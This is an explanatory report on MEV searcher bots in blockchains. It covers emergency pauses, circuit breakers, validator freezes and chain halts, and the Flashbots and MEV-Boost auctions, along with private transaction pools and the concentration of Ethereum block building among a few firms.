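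The evidence on turnover is consistent with this argument but doesn't really test it. In arbitrage against centralised exchanges, Wu and colleagues identified 23 searchers who together made nearly 99 percent of the trading volume before October 2024. Only 14 remained active after that, and 11 by early 2025, yet the daily number of trades rose over the study as a whole. One searcher, whom the researchers call Kayle, grew from a minor participant into one of the leaders. But the searchers who left may have done so because the survivors were outbidding them, so their departure doesn't show how the market would respond to suddenly losing a leader.

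Turnover was also high on Algorand, a chain that handled transactions in order of arrival. *A Study of MEV Extraction Techniques on a First-Come-First-Served Blockchain* (2023) followed 12 top searchers from February 2022 to June 2023 and found that only a few were active throughout.

Newcomers entered easily during the rush to trade two new tokens on Base in September 2025, but a small group of established bots made most of the arbitrages. According to Wu and Öz, the 464 blind bots that appeared only during the rush made 185,997 arbitrages, while the 40 others active that month made 403,464, about two-thirds of the total. Only 13 of these 504 bots still traded one of the tokens, AVNT, after the rush.

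The theft from jaredfromsubway in June 2026 should have been a better test, because it suddenly hit the operator that had dominated sandwiching for years. The Block describes the weeks of preparation and the 66 counterfeit tokens behind the attack but gives no figures for sandwiching afterwards. A count of sandwiches before and after the theft would show whether rivals took its place.

Searchers would probably be slowest to replace in arbitrage between centralized exchanges and the chain, where Wintermute and one unidentified firm dominate, because a new entrant would need capital and fast connections to several exchanges. If both firms stopped on the same day, trading would continue, but prices on the chain would probably be less accurate for a while.

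Stopping every bot at once would require some way to recognise them, and the protocol has none. Rule changes can discourage a particular technique, as Flashblocks did on Base, but the blind bots that remained there each sent more transactions. Another approach would be to stop everything the bots trade with. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) describes a "network freezer", in which every smart contract includes an emergency stop. This works only if every developer includes one, and many have deliberately left it out.

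### Contracts with and without a pause button

A contract with a pause function stores a yes-or-no value that records whether it is paused. Its other functions check this value before doing anything, and they all fail while the contract is paused. Only certain addresses, usually multisigs, can change the value. A multisig is an account that needs signatures from several keyholders.

A group of guardians at Aave can pause the whole system or a single token's market, which would immediately stop liquidation bots there. Aave also has a milder setting, called a freeze, that blocks new deposits and loans but still allows repayments and liquidations.

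Uniswap's main pools have no pause function. Uniswap Labs can remove a token from its website, but bots can still trade it because they call the contract directly.

Balancer, another exchange, tried a compromise. Its developers could pause a pool only during a fixed period after its creation, and after that nobody could interfere with it. On 3 November 2025, thieves exploited a flaw in Balancer's pools and in copies of them on several chains, and took about $128 million. The team could not pause the older pools because that period had expired. According to Elem and Talmon, the security firm Hypernative detected the attack and the team paused the newer pools in time to contain the loss.

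Even a working pause usually comes too late for the first victims. The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* cites the analytics firm Nansen, which traced the theft on Ethereum to two transactions less than 90 seconds apart. If keyholders need half an hour to act, they can protect only the money that thieves have not yet taken. At sBOLD, the bots had finished after eight minutes, and the pause came half an hour later.

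When nobody holds a key that can change a program, a public warning may be the only possible response to a flaw in it. In December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the chain's development, said today's computers could break a cryptographic system behind privacy services such as Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash's developers had given up control of its main pools in 2020, so they could not pause or repair them. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the Foundation urged users to withdraw their money and stressed that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe.

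People do use emergency powers when enough money is at stake. Elem and Talmon count 601 technical attacks in which such powers could have helped. People used them in only 130 of those attacks, but those 130 accounted for $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion lost.

### Brakes that work without people

Since people are too slow, some developers want contracts to halt automatically. In July 2023, Meir Bank and Philippe Dumonet proposed ERC-7265, a standard for a circuit breaker that any developer could add to a contract. The circuit breaker limits how quickly tokens can leave, according to Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts*. The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* (2023) describes it as a backstop that holds tokens before they leave.

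Suppose a contract holds 100 million dollars and allows 10 million to leave per hour. A thief who tries to take everything trips the breaker at 10 million. According to a Trust Wallet guide, the developer can have the breaker either cancel the withdrawal or let the transaction through but hold the tokens for a while.

Either choice would cause trouble for a lending contract. Liquidation bots, like thieves, remove a lot of collateral quickly, so a simple limit on withdrawals cannot distinguish between them. A bot that uses a flash loan needs the collateral within the same transaction, so even a delay would make its liquidation fail. A breaker that tripped in a crash would stop the bots when lenders needed them.

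A high limit would make this less likely. In October 2025, bots liquidated about $180 million on Aave in an hour, roughly half a percent of what its contracts had held that July. Those liquidations would not have reached a 10 percent limit on the total, but they might have reached a separate limit for each token, because liquidations can be concentrated in a few tokens.

Since January 2026, the sequencer of Linea, a layer-2 chain, has used a system called the Credible Layer to simulate each transaction before it runs and drop any that would break a rule written by the developers of the contract involved. For example, a rule might forbid a healthy account from becoming liquidatable in a single transaction. Elem and Talmon write that this method produces no false alarms, which is true only if the rule is right. A genuine fall in an oracle's price can make thousands of healthy loans liquidatable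 in one transaction, so a developer who applied the example rule literally would block correct prices.

### Refusing some transactions

The party that orders transactions can also leave some out. Builders and relays on Ethereum have tried this, and the results depend on how many take part. On smaller chains, validators have mostly done this against thieves.

After a $220 million theft from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, validators on the chain Sui refused transactions from two of the attacker's addresses, which trapped $162 million. Validators holding 90.9 percent of the stake then voted for an upgrade that recovered the money. Validators on Polygon also blocked the thief's transactions during the Balancer theft, according to a post collected by Bubblemaps.

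Sonic, another chain affected by that theft, froze the suspected thief's accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the chain still accepted signed permissions for another address to move the tokens. The thief used these to get 78.5 percent of the money out.

These measures target money at a known address. They would be much less effective against a trading strategy, since a searcher can move to a new address in seconds. Banning sandwiching itself would be harder still, because each half of a sandwich is an ordinary trade.

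Few chains have a built-in way to freeze funds. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains by the exchange Bybit, which found active freezing functions on 16 and the potential to add them with small changes on another 19. VeChain disputed its place on the list, arguing that its validators enforce a blocklist the community approved by vote and that no administrator can freeze an account alone.

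### One company's off switch

On most layer-2 chains, a single company runs the sequencer and can stop the chain by switching the sequencer off. Linea's operator did this in June 2024 after a theft from the exchange Velocore, and the chain produced no blocks for about an hour.

Users have some protection against a sequencer that stops or ignores them. On Arbitrum, they can force a transaction onto the chain after about a day by submitting it through a contract on Ethereum. This lets people recover their money, but it is too slow for a bot whose opportunity lasts less than a second.

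Accidents can stop these chains too. On 6 October 2026, Starknet stopped producing blocks after a network-wide upgrade, according to a notice from the infrastructure company Alchemy carried in Pingoru's *Starknet Mainnet block production stalled* (2026).

The company that runs such a chain could pause all the bots on it. The bots' operators rely on the company's interest in keeping the chain open, which on Base includes the fees from failed attempts.

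### Chains that have stopped

Chains with many validators have also stopped, sometimes by accident and sometimes on purpose.

| Date | Chain | Cause | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Solana | Bots flooded a token launch | No |
| April 2022 | Solana | Bots flooded the sale of digital collectibles | No |
| September 2022 | Solana | Misconfigured node | No |
| October 2022 | BNB Chain | Theft through a bridge | Yes |
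| November 2025 | Berachain | Theft through a copy of Balancer | Yes |
| December 2025 | Flow | Counterfeit tokens | Yes |
| October 2026 | Initia | Unbacked tokens | Yes |
| November 2026 | Cosmos Hub | Security flaw | Yes |

Bots caused two of the Solana outages. At noon UTC on 14 September 2021, a project called Grape began selling a new token on the exchange Raydium. According to the Solana Foundation's *9-14 Network Outage Initial Overview* (2021), bots sent so many transactions that they had the effect of a denial-of-service attack, although no money was lost. Solana had no priority fees at the time, so a bot's main way to improve its chances was to send more copies of its transaction.

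According to a timeline by the trading firm Jump Crypto (2021), the network stopped confirming blocks 12 minutes after the sale began. Validators then had to agree on a block to restart from, which took until 15:02. Instructions for the first restart attempt followed at 19:21, and the network was down for 17 hours in all. The bots' competition had stopped the market, along with everything else on Solana, without anyone deciding to stop it.

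The same thing happened on 30 April 2022, when bots rushing to buy digital collectibles brought the Solana network down for about seven hours. The outage that began on 30 September 2022 had a different cause. Fortune (2022) reports that a misconfigured node split the network, and that validators restarted it about six hours after Solana acknowledged the problem.

Validators can limit a theft by halting their chain, as BNB Chain's did in October 2022. An attacker had used a flaw in the chain's bridge to create BNB tokens worth about $570 million, and the BNB Chain team asked the 26 active validators to stop. The halt trapped most of the tokens on the chain, but about $100 million had already left.

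Berachain's validators stopped their chain during the Balancer theft while the team prepared to recover the money through a hard fork, a change of rules that every validator has to adopt. The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025) describes the halt as a decision the validators coordinated. About $12 million had left BEX, Berachain's copy of Balancer, and the operator of an MEV bot now held it.

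This operator claimed to be a white hat and, according to a report on MEXC, was willing to sign transactions in advance. He could not return the money while the chain was stopped. Berachain later recovered all of it, according to crypto.news, which describes him as the person behind the exploit. The Block calls him only the current holder of the money, which leaves open whether he had taken it from the thief.

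In December 2025, Flow's validators stopped their chain after somebody created counterfeit tokens and extracted about $3.9 million. They restarted it without reversing any transactions and restricted 1,060 addresses, less than 0.01 percent of the total.

On 23 October 2026, Initia stopped its main chain and the layer-2 chains connected to it after an attacker created unbacked tokens. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Initia detiene su red de blockchain tras un exploit con tokens* that there was still no restart date the next day.

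The Cosmos Hub stopped on 30 November 2026 because of a critical security flaw. Cosmos Labs, a company that develops its software, asked every validator to shut down. The validator company Figment explained the plan in a notice carried in Pingoru's *Cosmos Hub validator paused during network-wide emergency chain halt* (2026). Cosmos Labs would publish the repaired software only once validators with at least 67 percent of the voting power had stopped, and the restart would follow eight hours later. Cosmos Labs presumably wanted to wait because the repair would show attackers where the flaw was.

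### What a pause costs

Prices on other markets keep moving while a blockchain is paused. The loan in the earlier liquidation example has 15,000 dollars owed against 10 ETH and a liquidation threshold of 0.83. At an ETH price of 1,850 dollars, its health factor is 1.02, so the loan is safe. Suppose the chain stops and ETH falls to 1,500 dollars on other markets before the chain restarts.

If the chain had stayed open, the borrower could have avoided liquidation by repaying about 2,550 dollars. Otherwise, bots could have started repaying the debt when the collateral's price fell to 1,807 dollars, while the collateral still covered the debt. After the restart, the collateral is worth 15,000 dollars, which pays off only 14,286 dollars of debt after the bot takes its 5 percent bonus. The lenders are left with 714 dollars of bad debt.

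Aave tries to reduce this harm. After its guardians lift a pause, they can give borrowers up to four hours to add collateral or repay before liquidations resume. On layer-2 chains, a similar grace period can follow a sequencer outage, but only for loans with a health factor of at least 0.95. The loan in the example would have fallen to 0.83, so a bot could have liquidated it immediately.

Restarting a chain also takes preparation. Berachain's team had repaired software ready within hours, but then waited for partners to update their connections, including the price oracles used for liquidations. Otherwise, bots would have acted on old prices.

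Elem and Talmon weigh these costs in a formula:

expected cost = standing cost + probability of attack × (response time × loss per minute + disruption)

The standing cost is the loss of trust that comes from giving somebody the power to intervene, even if they never use it. Suppose an attack would drain $1 million a minute and has a 2 percent chance of happening. Keyholders who respond in 30 minutes limit the expected theft to $0.6 million, while a council that takes 75 minutes limits it to $1.5 million. If both cause the same disruption, keyholders are the better choice unless their standing cost exceeds the council's by more than $0.9 million.

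The formula counts disruption once, however long the pause lasts. This doesn't suit a lending market, because prices move further during a longer pause. If they move randomly, the typical change grows with the square root of time, so it is about 1.7 times as large after three hours as after one. Elem and Talmon regard such terms as aids to thinking that nobody can measure precisely.

The data suggest that a narrow response is no worse at limiting losses than a broad one. Actions against particular accounts or functions contained 43.5 percent of the damage on average, compared with 40.4 percent for actions against whole contracts or chains. The narrow actions were also slightly faster, with a median of 90 minutes against 114. People choose the response to suit the attack, so this comparison can't show what a different response would have achieved.

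### Could validators stop Ethereum?

The claim that nobody can halt the market is wrong for the Cosmos Hub and Berachain, because validators there can stop the chain and therefore the bots on it. A few dozen or a few hundred validators can coordinate within hours, and one company's request may be enough to make them do it.

Ethereum has produced blocks continuously since 2015. The closest it came to a halt was the DAO fork of 2016, when people changed the chain's record of ownership without stopping it. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract. In June of that year, an attacker used a flaw to move about 3.6 million ETH, then worth more than 50 million dollars, into a linked contract. The fund's rules kept the money there for several weeks, which gave people time to debate a response.

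On 20 July, most miners and users switched to software that moved the ETH to a contract where investors could reclaim it. Those who objected kept the old rules, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic. The episode shows that Ethereum's users can override a contract if enough of them agree. But the reversal took more than a month and depended on a delay that thieves today rarely face. After thieves stole about $1.5 billion of ETH from Bybit in February 2025, some people called for another reversal, but Ethereum's developers rejected the idea.

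In May 2023, Ethereum kept producing blocks even when many of its validators failed. A block normally becomes final, or practically irreversible, once validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for it. Twice that month, overloaded nodes missed so many blocks and votes that new blocks stopped becoming final. Most users noticed little, and both times the chain recovered without anyone intervening.

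The Cosmos Hub needs validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power to approve each block, so a third of the power can stop it. Ethereum needs only the proposer for the current slot to be online. If validators with a share s of the stake shut down, the average time between blocks is

12 / (1 − s) seconds

If validators holding two-thirds of the stake stopped working, a block would arrive every 36 seconds on average, and if those holding 90 percent stopped, every two minutes. The protocol also gradually reduces the deposits of absent validators until the active ones again hold two-thirds of the stake. A strike would therefore slow the bots and cost the strikers money, but it would stop the market only if almost every validator joined.

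Validators would also have a reason not to join. With fewer blocks, prices on the chain would drift further from those on exchanges, and each remaining block would contain more arbitrage. Searchers would bid more for a place in it, so a validator who stayed online would earn more than usual.

This defence has weaker points. Most validators use one of a few programs, and a serious bug in the most popular one could do more damage than a strike. Large staking companies each control many validators, so a government would not have to persuade every validator separately. Validators might all agree to halt if a flaw threatened the value of ETH, since their deposits are in ETH. Nobody has tested whether they could agree within hours, as the Cosmos Hub's validators did.

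## How did the auction move into private channels?

Nobody can switch off Ethereum's searcher bots, but since 2021 most of them have relied on private intermediaries to get their transactions into blocks. They gave up open bidding because losing bidders still paid for their failed transactions, and because generalised front-runners could see the trade behind any bid in the mempool.

### Flashbots' sealed auction

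In January 2021 the company Flashbots launched an auction that solved both problems. A searcher put its transactions into a bundle, an ordered group that a miner had to include as a whole or not at all. The bundle contained a payment to the miner and could contain another user's pending transaction. A sandwich bot, for example, could bundle its purchase, the victim's trade and its own sale, so it no longer risked buying a token without the victim's trade following.

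The searcher sent the bundle to a relay, a server run by Flashbots, which forwarded it to miners running a modified version of Ethereum's software. Miners picked the bundles that paid them most. Searchers could not see each other's bids, and a losing bundle never reached the chain, so it cost the searcher nothing.

Miners could still read the bundles and steal the trades, so Flashbots vetted every applicant and banned miners who tampered with a bundle. Searchers also had to trust Flashbots, which promised confidentiality informally rather than by contract, according to *Time to Bribe* (Wahrstätter, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). One company now controlled access to the best route into a block, although anyone it excluded could still use the mempool.

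Miners joined quickly because the extra income carried almost no risk. Weintraub, Torres and colleagues (2022), in *A Flash(bot) in the Pan*, estimated that participating miners had 61.7 percent of Ethereum's computing power by March 2021 and 97.6 percent by May. They counted all of a miner's power in any month when the miner produced at least one Flashbots block. Flashbots' own estimate had reached only 74.5 percent when they wrote, but Flashbots did not publish its method. No more than 55 miners took part in any month.

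### One block under proof of stake

Flashbots could vet a few dozen miners, but when Ethereum moved to proof of stake in September 2022, anyone with 32 ETH could become a validator. Searchers could not safely show their bundles to all of them. Flashbots' answer was MEV-Boost, open-source software that lets a proposer sell the right to build its block without seeing the contents first. It separates the work among searchers, builders, relays and proposers:

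1. A searcher sends a bundle to one or more builders, with a payment that the builder receives only if the bundle reaches the chain.
2. Each builder combines bundles, other private transactions and transactions from the mempool into the most valuable block it can find.
3. The builder sends this block to a relay, along with a bid for the proposer.
4. The relay checks that the block is valid and pays what the builder promised, and keeps the contents secret.
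5. The proposer asks the relays for their best bids. It receives only the block's header, a short summary that includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents.
6. The proposer signs the header of the block it chooses. It can no longer swap in another block without risking part of its deposit.
7. The relay releases the contents, and the block goes out to the network.

Searchers' bids to builders are sealed, but builders can see the highest bid at a relay and try to beat it. Canidio and Pahari (2025), in *Becoming Immutable*, compare this stage to an auction with rising bids. Builders keep submitting new versions of their blocks as bundles arrive and prices change. Up to 5,000 candidate blocks are discarded for each one that joins the chain.

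Daian and colleagues had predicted sealed bids under proof of stake, because a fixed block schedule would let every bot wait until the last instant. Searchers did move to sealed bids, but about 19 months before proof of stake, while miners were still finding blocks at random. Bots did not need a predictable deadline once a relay could hide their bids. Builders still bid openly and repeatedly under proof of stake, despite its fixed schedule.

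The proposer decides when to stop taking bids and can earn more by waiting. Wahrstätter and colleagues found that in the first months of MEV-Boost, the average bid peaked 2.78 seconds into the slot, at about twice its level two seconds before the slot began. But a proposer that waits too long may lose the block, because other validators won't receive it in time to vote for it.

Each party has to trust at least one other:

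| Party | What it hands over | Whom it trusts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | A readable bundle | Each builder that receives it | The builder copies the trade |
| Builder | A complete block | The relay | The relay leaks the contents |
| Proposer | A signature on a block it has not seen | The relay | The block is invalid, underpays or never appears |
| User of a private service | A pending trade | The service, builders and sometimes searchers | Somebody sandwiches the trade |

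The danger to builders and searchers materialized in April 2023, when a validator used a flaw in a relay to steal from sandwich bots. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* models the risk that a builder will copy a searcher's trade. The searcher can bid low and accept this risk, or bid enough to remove the builder's incentive to copy. Suppose a trade is worth 100 USDC and a builder that copied it could earn 80. If the searcher bids at least 80, the builder gains nothing by copying. Because searchers cannot be sure that a builder is honest, even an honest builder earns more from these higher bids.

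### Who keeps the profit?

Sealed bidding passes most of a trade's profit to whoever controls the block. Suppose two bots both find the price gap worth 610 USDC from the first worked example. If both bid 600, each wins half the time and keeps 10 USDC when it does, so it earns 5 on average. If one bids 601 instead, it wins every time and keeps 9. If bids rise in steps of one USDC, each bot gains by outbidding the other until both bid about 608. The winner then gives up more than 99 percent of its profit. In the open auction for Free Coin, the winner gave up only 2 percent because the block closed before the bidding went far.

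If both bots send their bundles to two builders, the competing builders pass nearly all of the 608 USDC to the proposer, as apparently happened in the sBOLD attack. A builder that alone has the bundle can keep much more, so exclusive deals matter a great deal in the market for blocks.

Real searchers keep more than this example suggests, since they differ in costs, speed and information. *Open vs. Sealed* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.2 million transactions from three services that handle private orders. It found that competition varied greatly between types of MEV and that a few trades were worth far more than the rest. Searchers look at the same market prices, so their valuations rise and fall together, and the choice between an open and a sealed auction can change what the seller earns. The standard theorem that both formats raise the same revenue on average assumes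 that bidders value the prize independently.

The early data fit the prediction that searchers would lose out. Weintraub and colleagues compared sandwiches made through Flashbots with others:

| Average profit per sandwich | Without Flashbots | With Flashbots |
|---|---|---|
| Miner | 0.048 ETH | 0.125 ETH |
| Searcher | 0.13 ETH | 0.02 ETH |

On these averages, the miner's share of the combined profit rose from 27 to 86 percent. The two groups of sandwiches also differed in other ways, so the auction may not explain the whole increase, but a change this large is hard to attribute to the choice of trades alone. One of Flashbots' stated goals had been to spread the benefits of MEV more widely.

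Builders have since taken a large cut too. From the start of 2024, validators received $1.36 billion from blocks and builders kept $400 million, according to Greenfield. The validators' share was about 77 percent, before any refunds that builders paid later.

### Do private pools leave people better off?

A private pool is any channel that delivers transactions to block producers without showing them to the public. It can hide an ordinary user's trade from bots, but it also gives bots a better way to attack trades that are still public. Capponi, Jia and Wang model the overall effect in *Do Private Transaction Pools Mitigate Frontrunning Risk?* Their model has two competing attackers, one user whose trade the attackers can front-run, other users whose transactions they cannot exploit, and validators who decide whether to accept private transactions.

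If a fraction α of validators accept them, a private transaction has at most that chance of getting into the next block. The vulnerable user has to weigh this delay against the risk of an attack. Suppose that executing the trade is worth v dollars to the user, and that with probability p the attackers spot it and take c dollars. Leaving aside any difference in fees, the user's expected gains are

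public pool: v − p × c

private pool: α × v

If a transaction is worth 100 dollars to a user and has a 50 percent chance of a front-running attack that would cost them 20 dollars, sending it through the public pool is worth 90 dollars on average. The user therefore goes private only if more than 90 percent of validators accept private transactions. If the attack would cost 4 dollars, the threshold rises to 98 percent. Private pools therefore help users mainly when front-running is a serious threat.

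Attackers bid in both the private and public pools. Validators that accept private transactions run them first, so each attacker bids its entire profit in the private pool. It also bids in the public pool in case the next validator doesn't accept private transactions. Any single validator gains by joining the private pool and collecting these high bids. But if too many join, the vulnerable user moves there too, and the attackers have nothing left to bid for. Some validators may therefore stay out to keep the front-running going.

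Private pools thus neither end front-running nor lower fees in this model, but they still raise total welfare. An attack moves money from one person to another without changing the total, but it also takes up space in the block. If it pushes out a transaction worth 3 dollars to somebody else, those 3 dollars are lost. Private pools reduce this waste, and they eliminate it if every validator joins.

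The model treats failed bids as free, so it leaves out the block space that bots save by bidding privately and probably understates the benefit. It also overstates the protection, because it assumes that nobody inside the private pool misuses what they see. Validators have not stayed out, as the model suggested they might, and nearly all of them now take blocks that contain private transactions.

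Its prediction about attackers has held up well. Weintraub and colleagues found 99,928 sandwiches between November 2021 and March 2022. Bots sent 81 percent of them through Flashbots, 13 percent through other private pools and less than 6 percent through the mempool, while the victims' trades were public. Two mining pools, Flexpool and F2Pool, also appeared to be running a few of their own sandwiches, since private sandwiches from certain accounts turned up only in their blocks.

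The evidence on fees is less clear. Gas prices fell steeply in April 2021, and Weintraub and colleagues suggest that ordinary users paid less because bots had moved their bidding wars to private channels. This is plausible, but a single fall in a volatile market is weak evidence against the model's result that fees don't drop.

### Private submission for ordinary users

An ordinary user can avoid the mempool by changing their wallet's RPC endpoint, the server to which it sends transactions. Many wallets and exchanges now do this automatically. A basic private service forwards the transaction straight to builders. An order-flow auction also shows some of the transaction's details to searchers, who bid for the right to trade immediately after it. The service rejects bids that would harm the user, such as sandwich attacks, and returns part of the winning bid to the user.

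Suppose a user's swap leaves a price gap worth 100 USDC, and the highest bidder among searchers offers 90 USDC to trade right after it. By default, Flashbots' MEV-Share returns 90 percent of the extracted value to users, according to CryptoSlate. If that percentage applies to the bid, the user gets 81 USDC, the builder and proposer share 9, and the searcher keeps 10.

Some services also refund priority fees, usually 90 percent, but Rosenmayr and Samadi point out that the refund often goes to the wallet company. People who swap tokens inside MetaMask now pay an average priority fee of about $1.20 per transaction, up from $0.15 in early 2024, and generally don't receive these refunds. A company whose wallet suggests the fee has a reason to set it too high if the company also collects the refund. Because services pay refunds in periodic lump sums, blockchain data don't show how much of the increase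 comes from this incentive.

Private submission protects most trades. In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) confirmed 117,581 sandwiches of public transactions in November and December 2024 but only 2,932 of private ones, which cost their victims about $409,000. Their counts imply that bots sandwiched roughly one in 30 public swaps and fewer than one in 2,000 private swaps. The true gap is smaller because many private swaps belong to bots that are hard to sandwich.

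Mancino and Rezzoli also followed 36,205 users after their first public sandwich. Within 60 days, 37 percent had made a private transaction, and the share was 54 percent among those hit for the seventh time. The study has no comparison group, and wallets were moving people to private channels anyway, so these figures may not reflect users learning to protect themselves. Those who switched had lost about as much as those who didn't.

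The remaining attacks seem to come from leaks. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) looked for bots that specialised in sandwiching private transactions on Ethereum between July 2023 and June 2026. They found 30,607 attacks by seven bots, which probably all belonged to one operator. The attacks made a total gross profit of only about $622,000, or about $20 each. The bots often traded without knowing exactly where the victim's transaction would land, typically with dozens of unrelated transactions in between.

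No builder's blocks contained a suspicious share of the attacks, so the researchers looked at order-flow auctions. At least 63 percent of the victims' transactions had passed through one. Some had gone through two, which can reveal more than either does alone. MEV-Share gives searchers selected details of a trade and a scrambled version of its identifier. A rival service, MEVBlocker, removes details that would help a sandwich bot and mixes real trades with decoys. A searcher who watches both can scramble MEVBlocker's identifiers in the same way and look for matches. Each match identifies a real trade among the decoys and lets the searcher combine the details from both services.

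A third service, Blink, shows complete transactions to approved searchers. Its records include most of the later victims, but this does not prove that the attacker got the information from Blink. One of the researchers works for Flashbots, which competes with Blink.

A searcher can profit from the price gap a swap leaves only if there is another pool to trade against. For 62 percent of the victims whose attack began in the same block, Heimbach and colleagues ruled out any profitable trade of this kind among the exchanges they covered. These users had accepted the risk of showing their trades to searchers with almost no chance of a refund. A service can avoid this by showing searchers only the trades likely to earn a refund, as MEVBlocker tries to do.

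Private transactions can also become public by accident. The network occasionally discards a block that arrived too late, but by then everyone has seen the transactions in it. Bots later sandwiched 2,875 private transactions that such blocks had probably exposed.

Hiding the mempool does not by itself prevent sandwiching. Solana has no public mempool, but its validators and some trading applications see transactions early. Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million sandwiches there over the same three years, with gross profits of $383 million.

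### How much of Ethereum is private now?

The answer depends on what one counts, because people are most likely to hide the transactions that bots could exploit.

| Measure | Private share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All transactions | 35% or 50% | Early 2025 |
| Fees paid | Almost 70% | Early 2025 |
| Transactions on decentralised exchanges | 80% | Early 2025 |
| Volume on decentralised exchanges | 92% | Mid-2026 |

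The most recent figure comes from Rosenmayr and Samadi, and the other rows mostly from *Expanding Mempool Perspectives*, a post on Ethereum's research forum. The post put the private share of all transactions at about 35 percent and said it had been stable since June 2024. Mancino and Rezzoli found almost the same share in January 2025 but 50.1 percent in February. They used one archive of the mempool, whereas the forum post combined two. A gap in a single archive would make public transactions look private, so the forum post's figure is more convincing for February.

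MEV-Boost's share is easier to measure because relays report the blocks they deliver. That share reached about 90 percent within two months of MEV-Boost's launch. In May 2026, relays delivered 207,575 of Ethereum's 222,430 blocks, or 93.3 percent, according to ethPandaOps' *When Self-Built Blocks Arrive* (2026). Validators built the other 6.7 percent themselves.

About 80 percent of the self-built blocks came from validators that had registered with a relay and asked for bids, then fallen back on their own block. *The 6.99% without PBS*, a post on Flashbots' forum, analysed 8.86 million blocks and attributed about half of the self-built ones to minimum bids set by validators. A validator can set its software to reject bids below a chosen amount, and when there is little MEV, no builder offers that much.

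This fallback limits the power of the relays. If they all failed, validators could still build blocks from the mempool. Those blocks would be emptier at first, because validators building alone do not receive private transactions. In early 2025, a typical self-built block used 5 to 10 million gas, while one from a builder used 15 million or more. Bots would lose their usual route but could return to bidding in public, where they would again face the costs that made them leave.

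Ethereum's developers want to make relays less necessary. An upgrade called Glamsterdam would build the exchange between builder and proposer into the protocol, so a proposer could count on the builder's payment without trusting a relay. The upgrade is due to reach Hoodi, a test network, on 15 December 2026, but EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports developers have not set a date for Ethereum itself.

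## Why do so few firms build Ethereum's blocks?

A few firms have built most of Ethereum's blocks since late 2023, and one firm, Titan, now builds about half. Anyone can run a builder and bid for blocks, and the basic software is free. But a block is worth only what its transactions pay, and the transactions that pay most tend to go to builders that already win often.

### How exclusive order flow feeds on itself

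Private order flow bypasses the public mempool but may reach many builders. Exclusive order flow goes to only one builder, which changes who gets the money.

Suppose two builders, A and B, can each build a block worth 0.10 ETH from transactions that both have received. A searcher then offers 0.03 ETH to have an arbitrage run first.

| Searcher sends the trade to | Value of A's block | Value of B's block | A's winning bid | A keeps |
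|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both builders | 0.13 ETH | 0.13 ETH | About 0.13 ETH | Almost nothing |
| A only | 0.13 ETH | 0.10 ETH | Just over 0.10 ETH | About 0.03 ETH |

If both builders have the trade, nearly all of its value goes to the validator. If only A has it, A just has to beat a block worth 0.10 ETH. A can then refund 0.02 ETH to the searcher and still make a profit. The searcher and A both gain, while the validator receives 0.03 ETH less.

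Searchers have other reasons to deal with a single builder. That way, they reveal their strategies to fewer people and can ask for services that the standard auction lacks, such as an exact position in the block, according to *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026).

The drawback is that the trade doesn't reach the chain if the chosen builder loses. If a builder wins a share s of all blocks, a transaction sent only to that builder waits on average

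12 / s seconds

The average wait for a block is 24 seconds with a builder that wins half of them and four minutes with one that wins 5 percent. The formula slightly overstates the wait for valuable trades, because they help the builder win. Many arbitrages disappear after one block, so a searcher who deals exclusively with a small builder will miss most of them. Large builders can therefore attract exclusive flow more easily, which lets them bid more, win more blocks and attract more searchers.

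### What it costs to get in

A new builder receives few transactions from outside the mempool. To win blocks, it has to subsidise them by paying the proposer more than the block earns.

In *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market*, Yang, Nayak and Zhang (2024) collected 5.57 billion bids from 3.8 million auctions between September 2022 and March 2024, and calculated how often the winning builder would have lost without a particular supplier's transactions. For five suppliers, the figure exceeded 50 percent for more than two weeks.

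One of the five, MEVBlocker, accepted only builders with at least 1 percent of the market, or about 72 blocks a day. Without private flow, a newcomer had to spend up to 1.4 ETH a day on subsidies to hold that share, or about 0.02 ETH per block. A trading firm could easily afford this, which was a few thousand dollars a day at the time, but it was at least as much as small builders earned.

The greater risk is that the subsidies never pay off. A builder called tbuilder spent 79 ETH on them in the six months from October 2023. It ended the period with about 1 percent of the market and a loss of 77 ETH, as Öz, Sui and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?*

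A market with few builders can still be competitive. Yang and colleagues examined 147,926 auctions from 2023 and found that in 89 percent of them, the winner paid at least as much as the runner-up's block was worth. The other auctions cost proposers 221 ETH, about 1 percent of their total income. But this test doesn't capture the effect of exclusive flow. In the example above, A bids more than B's block is worth, so the auction passes, but the validator would have earned 0.03 ETH more if both builders had received the trade.

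### When the searcher owns the builder

Öz and colleagues studied 1.19 million blocks from October 2023 to March 2024. Although 39 builders won at least one block, three built about 80 percent of the blocks: beaverbuild with 35 percent, and rsync and Titan with 23 percent each. Transactions that never appeared in a monitored mempool provided 67 percent of the blocks' value and used 20 percent of the gas. The researchers call these transactions exclusive, but some probably went to several builders.

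Builders with more varied order flow won more blocks, while those with exclusive suppliers made more profit. Two of the three leading builders were affiliated with a supplier. The trading firm SCP ran beaverbuild, and Wintermute ran rsync.

A firm that runs both a searcher and a builder has an advantage in the auction. When its searcher pays its builder, the money stays within the firm, so the only real cost is the bid to the proposer. The builder can therefore put the full profit from an arbitrage towards that bid, whereas an independent searcher would want to keep some of it.

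Payments between a firm's searcher and its builder also make profits hard to measure. Wu and colleagues found that SCP and Wintermute paid their own builders nearly 90 percent of their revenue from trades in those builders' blocks. Both looked like searchers with thin margins, although each firm as a whole could be very profitable.

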